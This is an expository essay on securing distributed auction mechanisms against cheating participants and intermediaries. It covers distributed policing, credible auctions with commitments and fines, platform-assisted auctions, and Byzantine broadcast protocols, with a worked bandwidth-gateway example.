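Apt and colleagues call their remedy distributed policing because the participants' own processes identify the cheats. Registration and bidding go ahead as before, but the remaining steps are new.

1. Every process computes the decision and tax scheme for itself, even if it is slow.
2. It sends them only to its local registry.
3. The registry sends the same copy to all the other processes, and accepts only one tax scheme from each process per phase.
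4. Each process compares the results it receives with its own, and lists as honest the processes whose results match.
5. When the phase has ended, the honest processes settle the payments or, if someone has sent a false scheme, reconvene without the cheats.

Suppose X submits a scheme in which it pays 1 instead of 60. The other four see that the scheme differs from theirs and remove X. If they reconvene without X, it earns nothing, whereas it would have earned 40 by being honest. X also can't send one scheme to G1 and another to G2, because the registry accepts only one from X.

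Each process compares every result with its own calculation, not the majority's. If Y and Z joined X in submitting the same false scheme, G1 and G2 would still reject all three. A minority in this position knows the right result but cannot make the others pay.

### Whether honest processes end with the same list

Apt and colleagues state that every process ends with the same list, and that the honest processes therefore have common knowledge of who they are. A dishonest process can keep whatever list it likes, so the claim can hold only for the honest ones. For them, it follows from four conditions:

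- they have received the same types from everyone;
- they apply the same rule, including the same way of breaking ties;
- they receive the same copy of each submitted result;
- all these copies arrive before the phase ends.

Any two honest processes then compute the same result, compare it with the same submissions and reach the same verdict on each sender.

The third condition requires the registry to send every tax scheme to every process, but the description is inconsistent about whether it does. In one passage, the registry sends a scheme only to the processes named in it and sends the rest just the decision. In the list of steps, it sends everything to everyone. If the registry uses the narrower distribution, the condition can fail. Suppose X submits the correct allocation with a scheme in which X pays G1 only 1 and Y pays G2 60. The scheme does not mention Z, so Z receives only the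 correct allocation and lists X as honest, while Y, G1 and G2 receive the scheme and do not list X as honest.

The condition about types is more serious, because policing depends on it but doesn't enforce it. Suppose X bids 50 to Z and 100 to everyone else. Z's process computes that Y and Z win and pay 50 each. All the others compute that X and Y win and pay 60 each, so they strike Z off even though Z was honest. If they reconvene without Z, the price falls to zero and X earns 100 instead of 40.

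The registry can prevent this by treating bids like results, accepting one from each process and sending the same copy to everyone. The change is small because the local registry in Apt and colleagues' design already broadcasts each type. Once X's process submits 100, the registry refuses any later bid of 50 or 70, so all the processes work from the bids 100, 80 and 60. G1 serves X, G2 serves Y, and both winners pay 60.

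Apt and colleagues also assume that the participants do not collude. A registry cannot detect an agreement they reach elsewhere. Z loses anyway with a bid of 60, so X and Y could pay it a little to bid zero. The price would then be zero, saving X and Y 120 between them. All the processes would still send consistent messages and compute the result correctly, so the policing would find nothing wrong.

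### What one corrupt registry could do

The whole design depends on the registries. Apt and colleagues assume that these run on secure machines, as do the relay hosts and the network, and they regard the security of these machines as a general problem that has nothing to do with mechanisms. Each registry handles only the messages of its own participants, which limits the harm that a single corrupt one can do. Even so, a corrupt registry that serves X, Y and Z could do any of the following:

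- pass on X's bid as 100 to G1 and as 70 to G2, which brings back the original equivocation;
- open X's lock early, so that X sees the other bids before it sends its own;
- alter the result that Y submits, so that the others strike Y off;
- report that Z missed the deadline, so that the others leave Z out and the price falls to zero.

An operator with a share in X's profit would have reason to do all of these. If recipients received two versions of a bid, they could not tell whether X or the registry was responsible. Apt and colleagues suggest that processes could encrypt messages with the recipients' public keys. This would hide the bids from the registry, but it would not show who wrote them, because anyone can encrypt with a public key. Signatures checked against genuine keys would expose alterations, but the registry could still discard Y's result or deliver two different bids that X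 had signed for the purpose.

### What to do with a second bid

Apt and colleagues state that no process can send more than one tax scheme in a phase, but they don't say what the registry does if a process tries. It could keep the first submission, keep the last one before a deadline, or void both. In each case, it should treat identical copies as one message, because a network fault may duplicate an honest participant's message. For bids, the choice of rule affects honest participants as well as cheats.

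| Rule | Can a bidder correct a mistake? | When can the registry pass bids on? | What can someone who sends a bid in Z's name achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first | No | At once | Replace Z's bid by arriving before it |
| Keep the last | Yes, until the deadline | After the deadline | Replace Z's bid by arriving after it |
| Void both | No | After bidding has closed | Cancel Z's bid |

Keeping the first bid from each name is the easiest rule to run, because the registry only has to record which names have already bid and needs no clock. However, each name must belong to a single registry, or two registries could each accept a different bid as that name's first.

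A registry that keeps the last bid should hold back all bids until the deadline. The standard lock opens as soon as a process has sent a bid, so Z could bid 60, read the bids of 100 and 80, and then raise its own to 79. Z would still lose, but X and Y would each pay 79 instead of 60. Bidding 79 without having seen the other bids would be risky, because if Y had bid only 70, Z would pay 70 for a unit it values at 60.

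Voiding both bids is the harshest rule for X, which loses its 40 by trying to equivocate. But it also makes sabotage easy, because anyone who can send one message in Z's name can remove the bid that sets the price. And if the registry passes bids on early, a bidder can see the others and then withdraw by sending a second bid.

Keeping each bidder's first bid seems the best choice for the gateway auction. A bidder who does best by bidding its true value has no reason to revise its bid except to correct a mistake, and a simpler registry is worth leaving an occasional mistake uncorrected.

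### How many messages it takes

Suppose all five processes, those of the two gateways and the three bidders, use one registry. In the policing phase, each process sends its result to the registry, which takes 5 messages. The registry then forwards each result to the other four processes, which takes another 20. The total is 25, or n² for n processes. Sending the results directly to each other would take n(n − 1) = 20 messages, so the registry adds only five.

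By the same count, the bids of X, Y and Z take 15 messages, so bidding and policing together take 40. The basic version takes 20 if only one process sends out a result, also through the registry.

The number of messages also depends on how the registries are arranged. If X and Y use one registry and the other three processes use another, each result has to be sent from one registry to the other, and the policing phase takes 30 messages. A single registry could wait for all five results and send each process one bundle, which would reduce the phase to 10 messages, but no process could start comparing results until the slowest had finished.

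The barriers require additional messages. In the method that Fokkink and colleagues describe, each trip of the token round five processes takes five messages. According to Apt and colleagues, Back To The Future needs two rounds of tokens when no process fails, plus other control messages in proportion to the ordinary ones. *System Description for a Scalable, Fault-Tolerant, Distributed Garbage Collector* cites a general lower bound that, in the worst case, any termination detection algorithm needs at least as many control messages as the computation itself uses. In that case, the policing phase would need at least 50 messages instead of 25.

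### The software and its tests

*A Distributed Platform for Mechanism Design* (Apt, Arbab and Ma, 2008) describes the system as about 12,500 lines of Java. In a later description, Apt and colleagues count about 9,000 lines in the two lowest layers and about 4,000 in the rest. Adding a second-price auction took 60 lines, because the lower layers do not depend on the mechanism.

They implemented many other mechanisms. One is an auction of several items in which each bidder can win at most one. The gateway auction is a simple case of it. Others are for public projects, buying a path through a network, and auctioning bundles of consecutive items. Another is a second-price auction that returns part of the payment to the bidders. They also implemented two mechanisms outside the Groves family. In one, participants report their types in sequence. The other, the Walker mechanism for public goods,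 relies on an equilibrium and is not strategyproof.

For one test, Apt and colleagues used three PCs at research institutions in Amsterdam and Leiden, with two registries and six players. One player arrived after the deadline, and the registry turned it away. The other five bid for three items:

| Items wanted | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Wins and pays 28 |
| 2 | 32 | Wins and pays 10 |
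| 1 | 19 | Wins and pays 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 60 | Loses |
| 1 and 2 | 20 | Loses |

These are the correct VCG payments. Without the bidder for item 3, for example, the others could have had 60 + 19 = 79. With that bidder present they have 32 + 19 = 51, so the bidder pays the difference, 28.

The test shows that the software can run an auction across several machines and keep out a latecomer. No process in the test was dishonest. Apt and colleagues describe policing as an extension of the system but report no experiment on it. They also give no running times, message counts or results for large groups.

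The missing running times matter most for policing, which makes every process repeat the whole calculation. This is trivial for two units of bandwidth, but if each bidder may want any combination of items, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. VCG payments also require finding the best allocation again with each winner left out in turn. Petcu and colleagues divide the calculation among the participants instead of repeating it, and they did measure the computation required. On meeting-scheduling problems, reusing earlier results saved up to 87% of the work of solving the problem again without each participant.

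## When the intermediary has its own stake in the outcome

Many intermediaries sell their own goods or take a share of the price, so they have more reason to cheat than a registry operator who gains nothing from the result. Suppose an auctioneer owns one unit of bandwidth and collects sealed bids for it over private channels. X bids 100, Y bids 80 and Z bids 60, so under the second-price rule X should pay 80. The auctioneer tells Y and Z that X won at 80, but tells X that the next bid was 95. X pays 95, so its surplus is 5 instead of 20.

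No bidder can notice. X would have received the same message if Y had really bid 95, and what Y and Z hear is consistent with their own bids. Announcing a price of 95 to everyone would also go unnoticed. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out that each loser can suppose that another loser set the price, so Y would think Z had bid 95, and Z would think Y had. A rule of one message per bidder does not help, because all three bidders obeyed it.

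Akbarpour and Li collect cases from real auctions. A man who ran second-price auctions in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids. Some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after receiving bids.

### Credible auctions and the trilemma

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer promises to follow certain rules and then contacts the bidders one at a time, as if by telephone. Each bidder observes only its own conversation, whether it wins and what it pays. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything that each bidder observes has an innocent explanation. Write oᵢ(S, θ) for what bidder i observes when the auctioneer follows strategy S and the bidders' types are θ, and let S₀ be the promised strategy. Then S′ is safe if, for every i and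 every θ, there are some types θ̂₋ᵢ of the other bidders such that

oᵢ(S′, θ) = oᵢ(S₀, (θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)).

The explanation can differ between bidders. An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules.

Akbarpour and Li then ask which optimal auctions are credible. An auction is optimal if no other auction with voluntary participation has higher expected revenue in equilibrium. They assume that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same known distribution, which satisfies a regularity condition, and that only the winner pays. An auction is static if each bidder acts once without knowing the others' actions, as with sealed bids. An optimal auction can have any two of the properties static, strategyproof and credible, but not all three, and each pair leads to one familiar format. All three formats need the right reserve,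 the minimum price at which the seller will sell.

| Format | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A static, credible auction must be a first-price auction. If X's payment depended on the other bids, X could win with the same bid at two different prices. An auctioneer who has all the bids could then always charge the higher price and attribute it to a bid that X cannot see. To prevent this, X's payment must depend only on its own bid. But a bidder who pays its own bid makes no profit if it bids its true value, so X will bid less than 100.

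In an ascending auction, the price rises and each bidder either stays in or quits. Y quits at 80, and X should get the unit at that price. The auctioneer could pretend that Y is still bidding and push the price to 95, but does not know that X would go up to 100. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 120. The auctioneer then knows only that X's value lies between 80 and 120, so X will accept 95 with probability 25/40, or 62.5%. Pushing the price up earns 95 × 62.5%, or about 59, on average, which is less than the 80 from selling at once.

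Akbarpour and Li's proof generalises this. Under any safe deviation, a bidder still does best by staying in until the price reaches their true value. If such a deviation were profitable, the auctioneer could announce it as a new set of rules, and the bidders would act as before. The new auction would then bring in more than the optimal one, which is a contradiction. The proof holds only if the reserve is optimal, which in this example means 60. An auctioneer who had promised to start at 20 would gain by inventing bids up to 60.

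The ascending auction has both virtues, but it is slow. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, note that the number of bidders alone does not limit its number of rounds. Advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, and major exchanges have moved from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted more transparency.

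The first-price auction is less secure than the table suggests if the seller has a private cost of supplying the item. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that such a seller can gain by manipulating the reserve price during the sale, and concludes that no optimal static auction is credible in this setting.

Bidders can also protect themselves by sharing information after the auction. Akbarpour and Li prove that the more widely bidders share information, the fewer safe deviations remain, because the auctioneer needs one explanation that fits what everyone in a group has seen. If X and Y share information, the auctioneer can still claim that Z bid 95. If Z joins them, the auctioneer can only attribute that bid to an invented fourth bidder. A fixed list of participants prevents this only if the auctioneer has no false names on it.

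### Commitments and fines

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the trilemma by allowing two rounds and using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A bidder combines its bid b with a random string r and sends Commit(b, r). Nobody can work out b from the commitment, and the bidder cannot later open it as a different bid. The scheme must also be non-malleable, so that the auctioneer cannot turn a commitment to an unknown bid into a commitment to a bid one unit lower.

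In the simplest version, the bidders send commitments, and the auctioneer forwards them to everyone. The bidders then open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids and applies the second-price rule. The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 95 after reading X's bid, but can enter sealed bids of 85, 95 and 105 under false names beforehand. Once X has opened its bid of 100, the auctioneer opens 85 and 95 and leaves 105 sealed. X then pays 95, because the rules count an unopened bid as zero so that nobody can halt the sale by refusing to open one.

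In Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy, the Deferred Revelation Auction, anyone who does not open a commitment pays a fine to the winner. X received the commitments in the first round, so it knows how many fines to expect. With a fine of 60, an auctioneer that hides the bid of 105 is left with 95 − 60 = 35 instead of 80.

The auctioneer might get lucky and enter only the bid of 95. Whether this gamble pays on average depends on the fine and on the distribution of values. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, the only real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. One who enters a false bid of 2, and opens it only if the real bid is also 2, earns 1.5 on average, because ties go to the real bidder, who then pays 2. With a fine of 1 for hiding a bid, the auctioneer still earns 2 when the real bid is 2. When the real bid is 1, the auctioneer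 earns nothing, either because opening the false bid prevents a sale or because the fine for hiding it takes the whole price of 1. The average is then 1, the same as for an honest auctioneer.

### How heavy the tail is

If values have a known maximum, a fine above that maximum always works. For other cases, the results depend on how likely very high values are. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) its density. Auction theorists define the virtual value as

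φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

An optimal auction sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value φ(v), if it is not negative, so the optimal reserve r is the value at which φ reaches zero. A distribution is α-strongly regular if φ(v′) − φ(v) ≥ α(v′ − v) whenever v′ ≥ v. For values spread evenly between 0 and 120, φ(v) = 2v − 120, which gives α = 2 and r = 60. When α is at least 1, the chance of very high values falls at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. When α is between 0 and 1, it may fall more slowly, as a power of the value, as in the Pareto distribution, which economists often use for incomes. A distribution with α = 0 is called regular.

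Ferreira and Weinberg prove that for α ≥ 1, a fine equal to the reserve makes their auction credible with any number of bidders, assuming the auctioneer cannot break the commitment scheme. For α between 0 and 1, a large enough fine makes the auction fully credible with one bidder. With several bidders, a fine can bring the auctioneer's gain from cheating below any chosen fraction of revenue, but for some distributions no fine eliminates that gain.

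For some regular distributions, fines do not deter the auctioneer from cheating. Suppose a single bidder's value exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. Any fixed price p earns p × 1/p = 1 on average, and so does an honest auction. The auctioneer can enter m false bids, all far above the fine and far apart from one another, and open only those below the real bid. Each false bid works almost like a separate fixed price, adding nearly 1 to the average revenue. The real bid is so rarely high enough for the auctioneer to hide any false bids that the expected fines come to at most 1/m. Cheating therefore earns about m, and the auctioneer can make m as large as it likes.

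### What a public channel adds

When there are several bidders and their values are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, the auctioneer can cheat because it communicates with each bidder over a private channel. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) describes an attack in which the auctioneer closes the bidding at different times for different bidders. With X and Y as the bidders and f as the fine, the attack runs as follows.

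1. The auctioneer tells X that bidding has closed, and X opens its bid, b.
2. If b is very high, the auctioneer seals a false bid of b + f and sends it only to Y, who believes that bidding is still open.
3. The auctioneer then closes the bidding for Y, and Y opens its bid.
4. If Y's bid is above b + f, Y pays b + f instead of b, and the auctioneer gains f.
5. If Y's bid is between b and b + f, the auctioneer hides the false bid and loses f.
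6. If Y's bid is below b, X wins at the usual price.

The attack pays if a bidder who beats the bid b has more than a 50% chance of beating it by at least the fine f. With an exponential distribution and a fine equal to the reserve, that chance is 1/e, or 37%, so the auctioneer loses money on average. With a Pareto distribution, the chance approaches 1 as b rises, whatever the fine, because a bidder who beats a very high bid usually beats it by a wide margin.

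Chitra and colleagues give the participants a broadcast channel, which delivers every message to everyone at once. They suggest a public blockchain, because routing every message through the auctioneer cannot provide such a channel. The auctioneer can still add false bids but cannot delete, delay or alter anyone else's messages. X and Y now learn simultaneously that bidding has closed, so the auctioneer must seal every false bid before seeing a real one. A false bid that the auctioneer always opens only raises the reserve, which was already optimal.

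The bidders also pay deposits in advance, and the auction takes the fines from these deposits. Chitra and colleagues prove that the auction is credible for every α > 0 if the deposit is large enough. It is the first auction shown to be credible over a public channel but not over private ones. For regular distributions with α = 0, it can still fail to be credible, even with one bidder, because a single bidder learns nothing from a public channel that they wouldn't learn from a private one.

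The deposits may be impractically large. For α between 0 and 1, the proof uses a deposit of

r × (n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α).

With α = 1/2 this comes to 8nr, so with three bidders and a reserve of 60, each bidder would have to deposit 1,440 for a unit worth about 100. Chitra and colleagues name the size of the deposits as a limitation. They also mention an ascending version by Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg that works for all distributions, but in the worst case it has no limit on the number of rounds.

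With both gateways selling, there are two units and any two bidders can win. The possible sets of winners form a matroid, a structure in which all sets that cannot be enlarged have the same size. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Ganesh and Zhang extended the commitment auction to matroids for α-strongly regular values and proved that it is not credible beyond matroids. Their extension therefore covers the gateway auction, but not a sale in which one bidder wants a pair of items and two others want one item each.

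### Platforms that stand between buyers and sellers

So far the auctioneer has also been the seller. If G1 sells its unit through a platform, the platform can cheat both sides by telling X that the price is 95, telling G1 that it is 80, and keeping the other 15. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (Chung, Wu and Shi, 2025) therefore treats the seller and the platform as separate parties. In its model, a seller offers k identical items. The buyers and the seller each have a private channel to the platform, everyone can post to a broadcast channel, and anyone can take part under false names. At the end, each party accepts or rejects the result. If an honest party rejects it, a cheating platform and its partners earn nothing. Akbarpour and Li in effect rule out any cheating that a bidder might detect, whereas this platform may risk a small chance of detection if the likely gain is large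 enough.

Ideally, every buyer, the seller and the platform would do best by following the rules, and so would the platform and either side if they colluded. An ascending auction comes close to this. The price rises until at most k buyers remain. The platform then posts the final price publicly and sends the buyers and the seller their results. Each of them accepts only if the result matches the posted price, so the platform cannot quote 95 to one participant and 80 to another. The platform receives a fixed fee.

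Chung and colleagues prove that honesty is then best for each buyer, for the platform, and for the platform colluding with one buyer, even if they know everyone's value. For the seller, alone or colluding with the platform, honesty is best only on average, when values come from a regular distribution and the cheating party does not know them in advance. The auction may take as many rounds as there are possible values. A cryptographic version has the same incentive properties but needs only a constant number of rounds, and the platform's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

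Chung and colleagues also prove that most of the remaining compromises are unavoidable. For honesty to be the best strategy both for each buyer and for the platform colluding with one buyer, the platform's fee cannot depend on revenue. In the bandwidth sale, suppose the platform takes 10% of the price and colludes with Y. If Y bids 99 instead of 80, it still loses and pays nothing, but X pays 99 and the fee rises from 8 to 9.90. The same two requirements make a broadcast channel necessary, unless the seller takes an active part and the participants have a trusted way to learn each other's public keys.

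No auction can both make honest bidding the best choice for a buyer acting alone and protect against a platform that colludes with two buyers. In a second-price sale, X and Y could agree that Y will bid 60 instead of 80, which lowers the price X pays by 20.

An auction can do little against a seller and platform who already know the buyers' values. If they know that X values the unit at 100, they can enter a false bid of 99. Chung and colleagues prove that if an auction withstands even this, and honest bidding is best for buyers, it never earns more than some posted-price sale, in which the seller fixes a price before seeing any bids. The result assumes that the cheats have unlimited computing power. For single-round auctions, it also holds when their computing power is limited and they know only the distribution of values.

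All the impossibility results still apply when participants use secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs. Chung and colleagues call it a common misconception that these methods avoid the results. The methods can guarantee that the computation follows the rules, but they do not stop anyone from entering false bids or colluding.

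### Actions that everyone can check

*Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2007) compares two ways to run a sealed-bid auction. In one, the bidders give their bids privately to a mediator, who computes the result in secret and announces it. In the other, they hand over sealed envelopes, and someone opens them in front of everybody. The bidders do not need to trust the person who opens the envelopes, because they can watch and check everything that person does. But this reveals every bid, while an honest mediator reveals only the result.

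Either arrangement can distort the bids. If X suspects that the mediator will always set the price just below the winning bid, it will bid less than 100. If X wants to hide its true value from its competitors, it may misstate the value in its envelope or stay out of the auction. The public version of the commitment auction has this second problem too, because every bidder must eventually open its bid in front of the others.

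Izmalkov and colleagues prove that, in principle, participants can keep their information private without having to trust a mediator. Their procedure converts any mechanism in which participants report once into one that uses only envelopes and a device for shuffling them, like those used in lotteries and secret ballots. Participants have the same strategic options as with an honest mediator, and no group of them learns more than the result reveals. The proof covers physical envelopes, so programs on a network would need a substitute, such as exchanging messages among themselves in place of the mediator.

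A simpler idea is to use two intermediaries and compare their answers. Izmalkov and colleagues describe an auction with ten bidders in which everyone sends their bids to bidders 9 and 10, who each announce a winner and a price. If the announcements differ, there is no sale and everyone pays a fine. Honest announcements are an equilibrium, but so is an arrangement in which 9 and 10 ignore the other eight bids and hold a second-price auction between themselves, because they avoid the fine as long as their announcements match.

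### Inspecting the auctioneer at random

Having a trustworthy inspector check every sale is expensive. In *Secure Second Price Auctions with a Rational Auctioneer*, Catane and Herzberg (2013) propose a protocol that adds a supervisor whom everyone trusts, with only some sales being checked.

1. The supervisor publishes an encryption key, and the bidders use it to seal their bids.
2. The auctioneer posts the sealed bids on a bulletin board, such as a website.
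3. After the deadline, the supervisor releases the decryption key, and the auctioneer opens the bids and computes the result.
4. With probability α (unrelated to the α of the value distributions), the supervisor checks the result, and fines the auctioneer if it is false.
5. Otherwise the supervisor signs the result, and the auctioneer sends it to the winner.

The decryption key opens every bid, so the auctioneer cannot keep a false one sealed. Let U be what an honest auctioneer earns, U⁺ what a cheat earns without an inspection, and U⁻ what a cheat earns if the supervisor inspects. Honesty is best if, for every way of cheating,

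U ≥ (1 − α)U⁺ + αU⁻.

Suppose the auctioneer can gain 15 by charging X 95 instead of 80. If the supervisor inspects one sale in ten, the fine must be at least 15 × 0.9/0.1 = 135 to deter this. If it inspects one in four, a fine of 45 is enough.

Catane and Herzberg measure computation by counting modular exponentiations, the slowest step in many cryptographic schemes. By their formulas, in a sale with 100 bidders and a 10% chance of inspection, the auctioneer performs 201 exponentiations and the supervisor about 12 on average. Their figures imply that the auctioneer would perform more than 540,000 in an earlier scheme by Parkes and others, which proves every result correct.

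The saving depends on the auctioneer being able to pay the fine and caring only about its expected earnings. The supervisor also has to keep the decryption key secret until the deadline, because anyone who obtained it earlier could read the bids. A website can show different pages to different visitors, so the bidders need a way to confirm that they all see the same bulletin board.

### Deciding how much to trust an intermediary

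Participants should first find out how the intermediary earns its money. A platform that charges a fixed fee has no stake of its own in a higher price, although it may still collude with someone who does. If the platform takes a percentage or sells its own goods, participants should assume it will raise the price whenever it safely can.

An intermediary can take almost all of X's profit without risk if it reads the bids before its last chance to enter one, or before it announces a price that nobody can check. If it sees only sealed bids until everyone has the same final list of them, any attempt to do so is a gamble. If the participants can also recompute the result from the opened bids, they need to trust the intermediary only to keep the sale moving.

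Some participants cannot accept public bids, for instance because they compete in the same auction every day. They can use a first-price auction and accept that bidders will shade their bids, or an ascending auction if they have time for many rounds. They can also give their bids privately to a mediator and inspect it. They should then compare the most the mediator could gain from one sale, including any bribe from a bidder, with its deposit and the chance that an inspection would catch it. A mediator that could gain 15 and has deposited 50 is a reasonable risk if a supervisor checks one sale in four, but not if the supervisor checks one in ten.

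## Broadcasting one value to everyone without a trusted relay

Participants can check each other's messages instead of relying on an intermediary. Before selling anything, G1 and G2 could compare the bids they received from X and find that one is 100 and the other 70. But if G2 claims to have received 70, G1 cannot tell whether X equivocated or G2 is lying. Computer scientists call this the broadcast problem. One process must get a single value to all the others even though some of the processes, possibly including the sender, are dishonest.

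### What each kind of broadcast guarantees

Three kinds of broadcast are common. If the sender is honest, all three ensure that every honest process accepts the sender's value. They differ in what happens when the sender is dishonest.

- *Consistent broadcast*: no two honest processes accept different values, but some may accept a value while others accept nothing.
- *Reliable broadcast*: in addition, if one honest process accepts a value, all the others eventually accept it too. It is still possible that nobody accepts anything and everyone keeps waiting.
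- *Byzantine broadcast*: every honest process finishes, and all of them finish with the same result. The result may be a verdict that the sender is faulty.

The names vary between papers. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast in Sparse Networks*, by Duan, Nicely and Zhang, distinguishes consistent from reliable broadcast in the same way, but it treats "Byzantine generals problem" as another name for reliable broadcast, while most authors use it for Byzantine broadcast.

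*BFT Broadcast*, a set of online notes, shows that the first two kinds differ little when participants can sign messages. The sender signs its value and sends it to everyone. Each process signs a vote for the first value it receives and sends the vote to everyone. A process accepts a value once it has received votes for that value from n − t processes, which is four of the five in the gateway example if t = 1. Suppose X sends 100 to G1, Y and Z, sends 70 to G2, and then sends its vote for 100 only to G1. G1 now has four votes for 100 and accepts it, while the others have only three and keep waiting.

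This is consistent, but it can still ruin the auction. If G2 eventually goes ahead without a bid from X, Y gets nothing, just as when a registry left X off G2's list. To prevent this, a process that accepts a value also forwards the signed votes to everyone. G2 then sees four votes for 100 and accepts 100 as well, even though X sent it 70.

### Why three processes are not enough

Without signatures, broadcast is impossible if too many participants are dishonest. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), explain this with a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be a traitor. X, G1 and G2 can play the same parts. Consider two situations:

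1. X is honest and sends 100 to both gateways. G2 is dishonest and tells G1 that X sent it 70.
2. X is dishonest and sends 100 to G1 and 70 to G2. G2 is honest and tells G1 that X sent it 70.

G1 receives the same messages in both situations. It must accept 100 in the first, because X is honest there, so it also accepts 100 in the second. By the same reasoning with the gateways swapped, G2 must accept 70 in the second. The two honest gateways then hold different bids.

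Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting such informal arguments, of which they say to be very suspicious, and this one does not settle whether a longer exchange of messages would help. The course notes *Lecture 10* give a rigorous proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt. Suppose some protocol worked for three processes. We take two copies of each process, give one copy of X the bid 100 and the other the bid 70, and connect all six in a ring in this order: X with 100, G1, G2, X with 70, the other G1, the other G2. Each process then has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, as in the three-process network, and all six run the protocol honestly. We now consider the first G1 and G2, between the two copies of X.

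- As far as G1 and the X with 100 can tell, they are honest and G2 is cheating. G1 must therefore accept 100.
- As far as G2 and the X with 70 can tell, they are honest and G1 is cheating. G2 must therefore accept 70.
- As far as G1 and G2 can tell, they are honest and X is cheating. They must therefore accept the same value.

These requirements contradict each other, so no such protocol exists, however many rounds it takes.

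The classic limit for larger groups, n > 3t, follows from this. If a protocol could cope with t dishonest processes among 3t, three participants could each run t of those processes and so have a protocol for three that copes with one cheat, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also prove that approximate agreement needs just as many honest participants, so settling for nearly equal bids would not help the gateways.

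Signatures remove this limit in a synchronous network. G2 can show G1 a bid of 70 signed by X only in the second situation, because X never signed one in the first.

### Relaying signed values in t + 1 rounds

*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) gave a practical protocol for Byzantine broadcast with signatures. The number of messages in earlier protocols grew exponentially with t. This one works for any number of dishonest processes.

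1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. A process treats a value that arrives in round k as valid only if it carries the signatures of k different processes, including the sender's.
3. If a valid value is the first or second one that the process has seen from this sender, the process adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone in the next round.
4. After round t + 1, a process that has seen exactly one valid value accepts it. A process that has seen none, or more than one, records "sender fault".

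Nobody needs to relay a third value, because two are enough to convict the sender.

With five processes and t = 1, the protocol takes two rounds. In round 1, X sends a signed bid of 100 to G1 and Y, and a signed bid of 70 to G2 and Z. In round 2, each of the four adds its signature to the bid it received and passes it on. All four then hold both bids, each with X's signature and at least one other. They all record "sender fault" and treat X as not having bid, so X earns 0 instead of 40.

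The sellers also suffer, because the price falls from 60 to zero when only two bidders are left. The auction's rules on defaults should specify whether an equivocating bidder simply drops out.

The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the second rule by showing what goes wrong without it. Suppose processes accepted any value with X's signature, whenever it arrived. X could then send nothing in round 1, and in round 2 send 100 to G1 and 70 to G2. The protocol would end before the gateways could exchange these bids, so each would hold a single valid bid, and X's original attack would succeed. Under the rule, both gateways reject the late bids because each carries one signature instead of two.

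If t is 2, two rounds are too few. X could sign both bids in advance and have its accomplice Z sign them too. In round 2, Z would send 100 to G1 and 70 to G2, both with two valid signatures. A third round gives the gateways time to pass these bids on. X and Z cannot do the same in round 3, because a bid would then need a third signature, which they would have to get from someone honest.

The proof that honest processes always agree follows the same lines. Suppose an honest process receives a valid value v.

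- If v arrives before the last round, the process signs it and sends it to everyone, so all the honest processes have it one round later.
- If v arrives in round t + 1, it carries t + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to an honest process, which sent v to everyone when it signed.

In either case v reaches every honest process, unless an honest process did not relay it because it had already relayed two other values. Then every honest process has seen at least two values and records "sender fault". So all honest processes reach the same result. An honest sender signs only one value and sends it to everyone in round 1, so every honest process accepts it.

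Dolev and Strong also prove that no deterministic protocol can always finish in t rounds or fewer, even if the dishonest processes' only misbehavior is failing to relay messages.

The protocol has two practical weaknesses. First, every participant needs the right public keys from the start, so the participants must already have compared their copies of the list of names and keys. Second, a bid's validity depends on when it arrived, which a participant cannot prove afterwards. Decentralized Thoughts points out that the protocol therefore does not work for people who were offline and must ask the others for the result, if half or more of those others may be dishonest.

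### Sending, echoing and declaring ready

Gabriel Bracha's protocol, published in the 1980s, needs neither signatures nor a limit on message delays. It requires n > 3t, and each process must know who sent each message it receives. Decentralized Thoughts (2020) describes a version with the following thresholds.

1. *Send*: the sender sends its value to everyone.
2. *Echo*: each process sends everyone an echo of the first value it receives from the sender. It never echoes a second one.
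3. *Ready*: a process tells everyone that it is ready to accept a value when it has received n − t echoes of that value, or t + 1 ready messages for it.
4. *Accept*: a process accepts a value when it has n − t ready messages for it.

With n = 5 and t = 1, a process needs four echoes or two ready messages to declare itself ready, and four ready messages to accept. Each process counts its own messages too.

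Two honest processes cannot accept different values. Among five processes, any two groups of four share at least three members. If one group echoed 100 and the other echoed 70, those three would have echoed both. At most one process is dishonest, so at least two honest ones would have broken the rule against echoing twice. In general, two groups of n − t processes share at least n − 2t members, which is more than t when n > 3t. Echoes can therefore make honest processes ready for only one value. Ready messages cannot introduce another, because any t + 1 of them include at least one from an honest process.

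The ready step also ensures that if one honest process accepts a value, all of them do. A process that accepts has received n − t ready messages, and at least t + 1 of these come from honest processes, which sent them to everyone. Every honest process therefore becomes ready too and eventually receives enough ready messages to accept.

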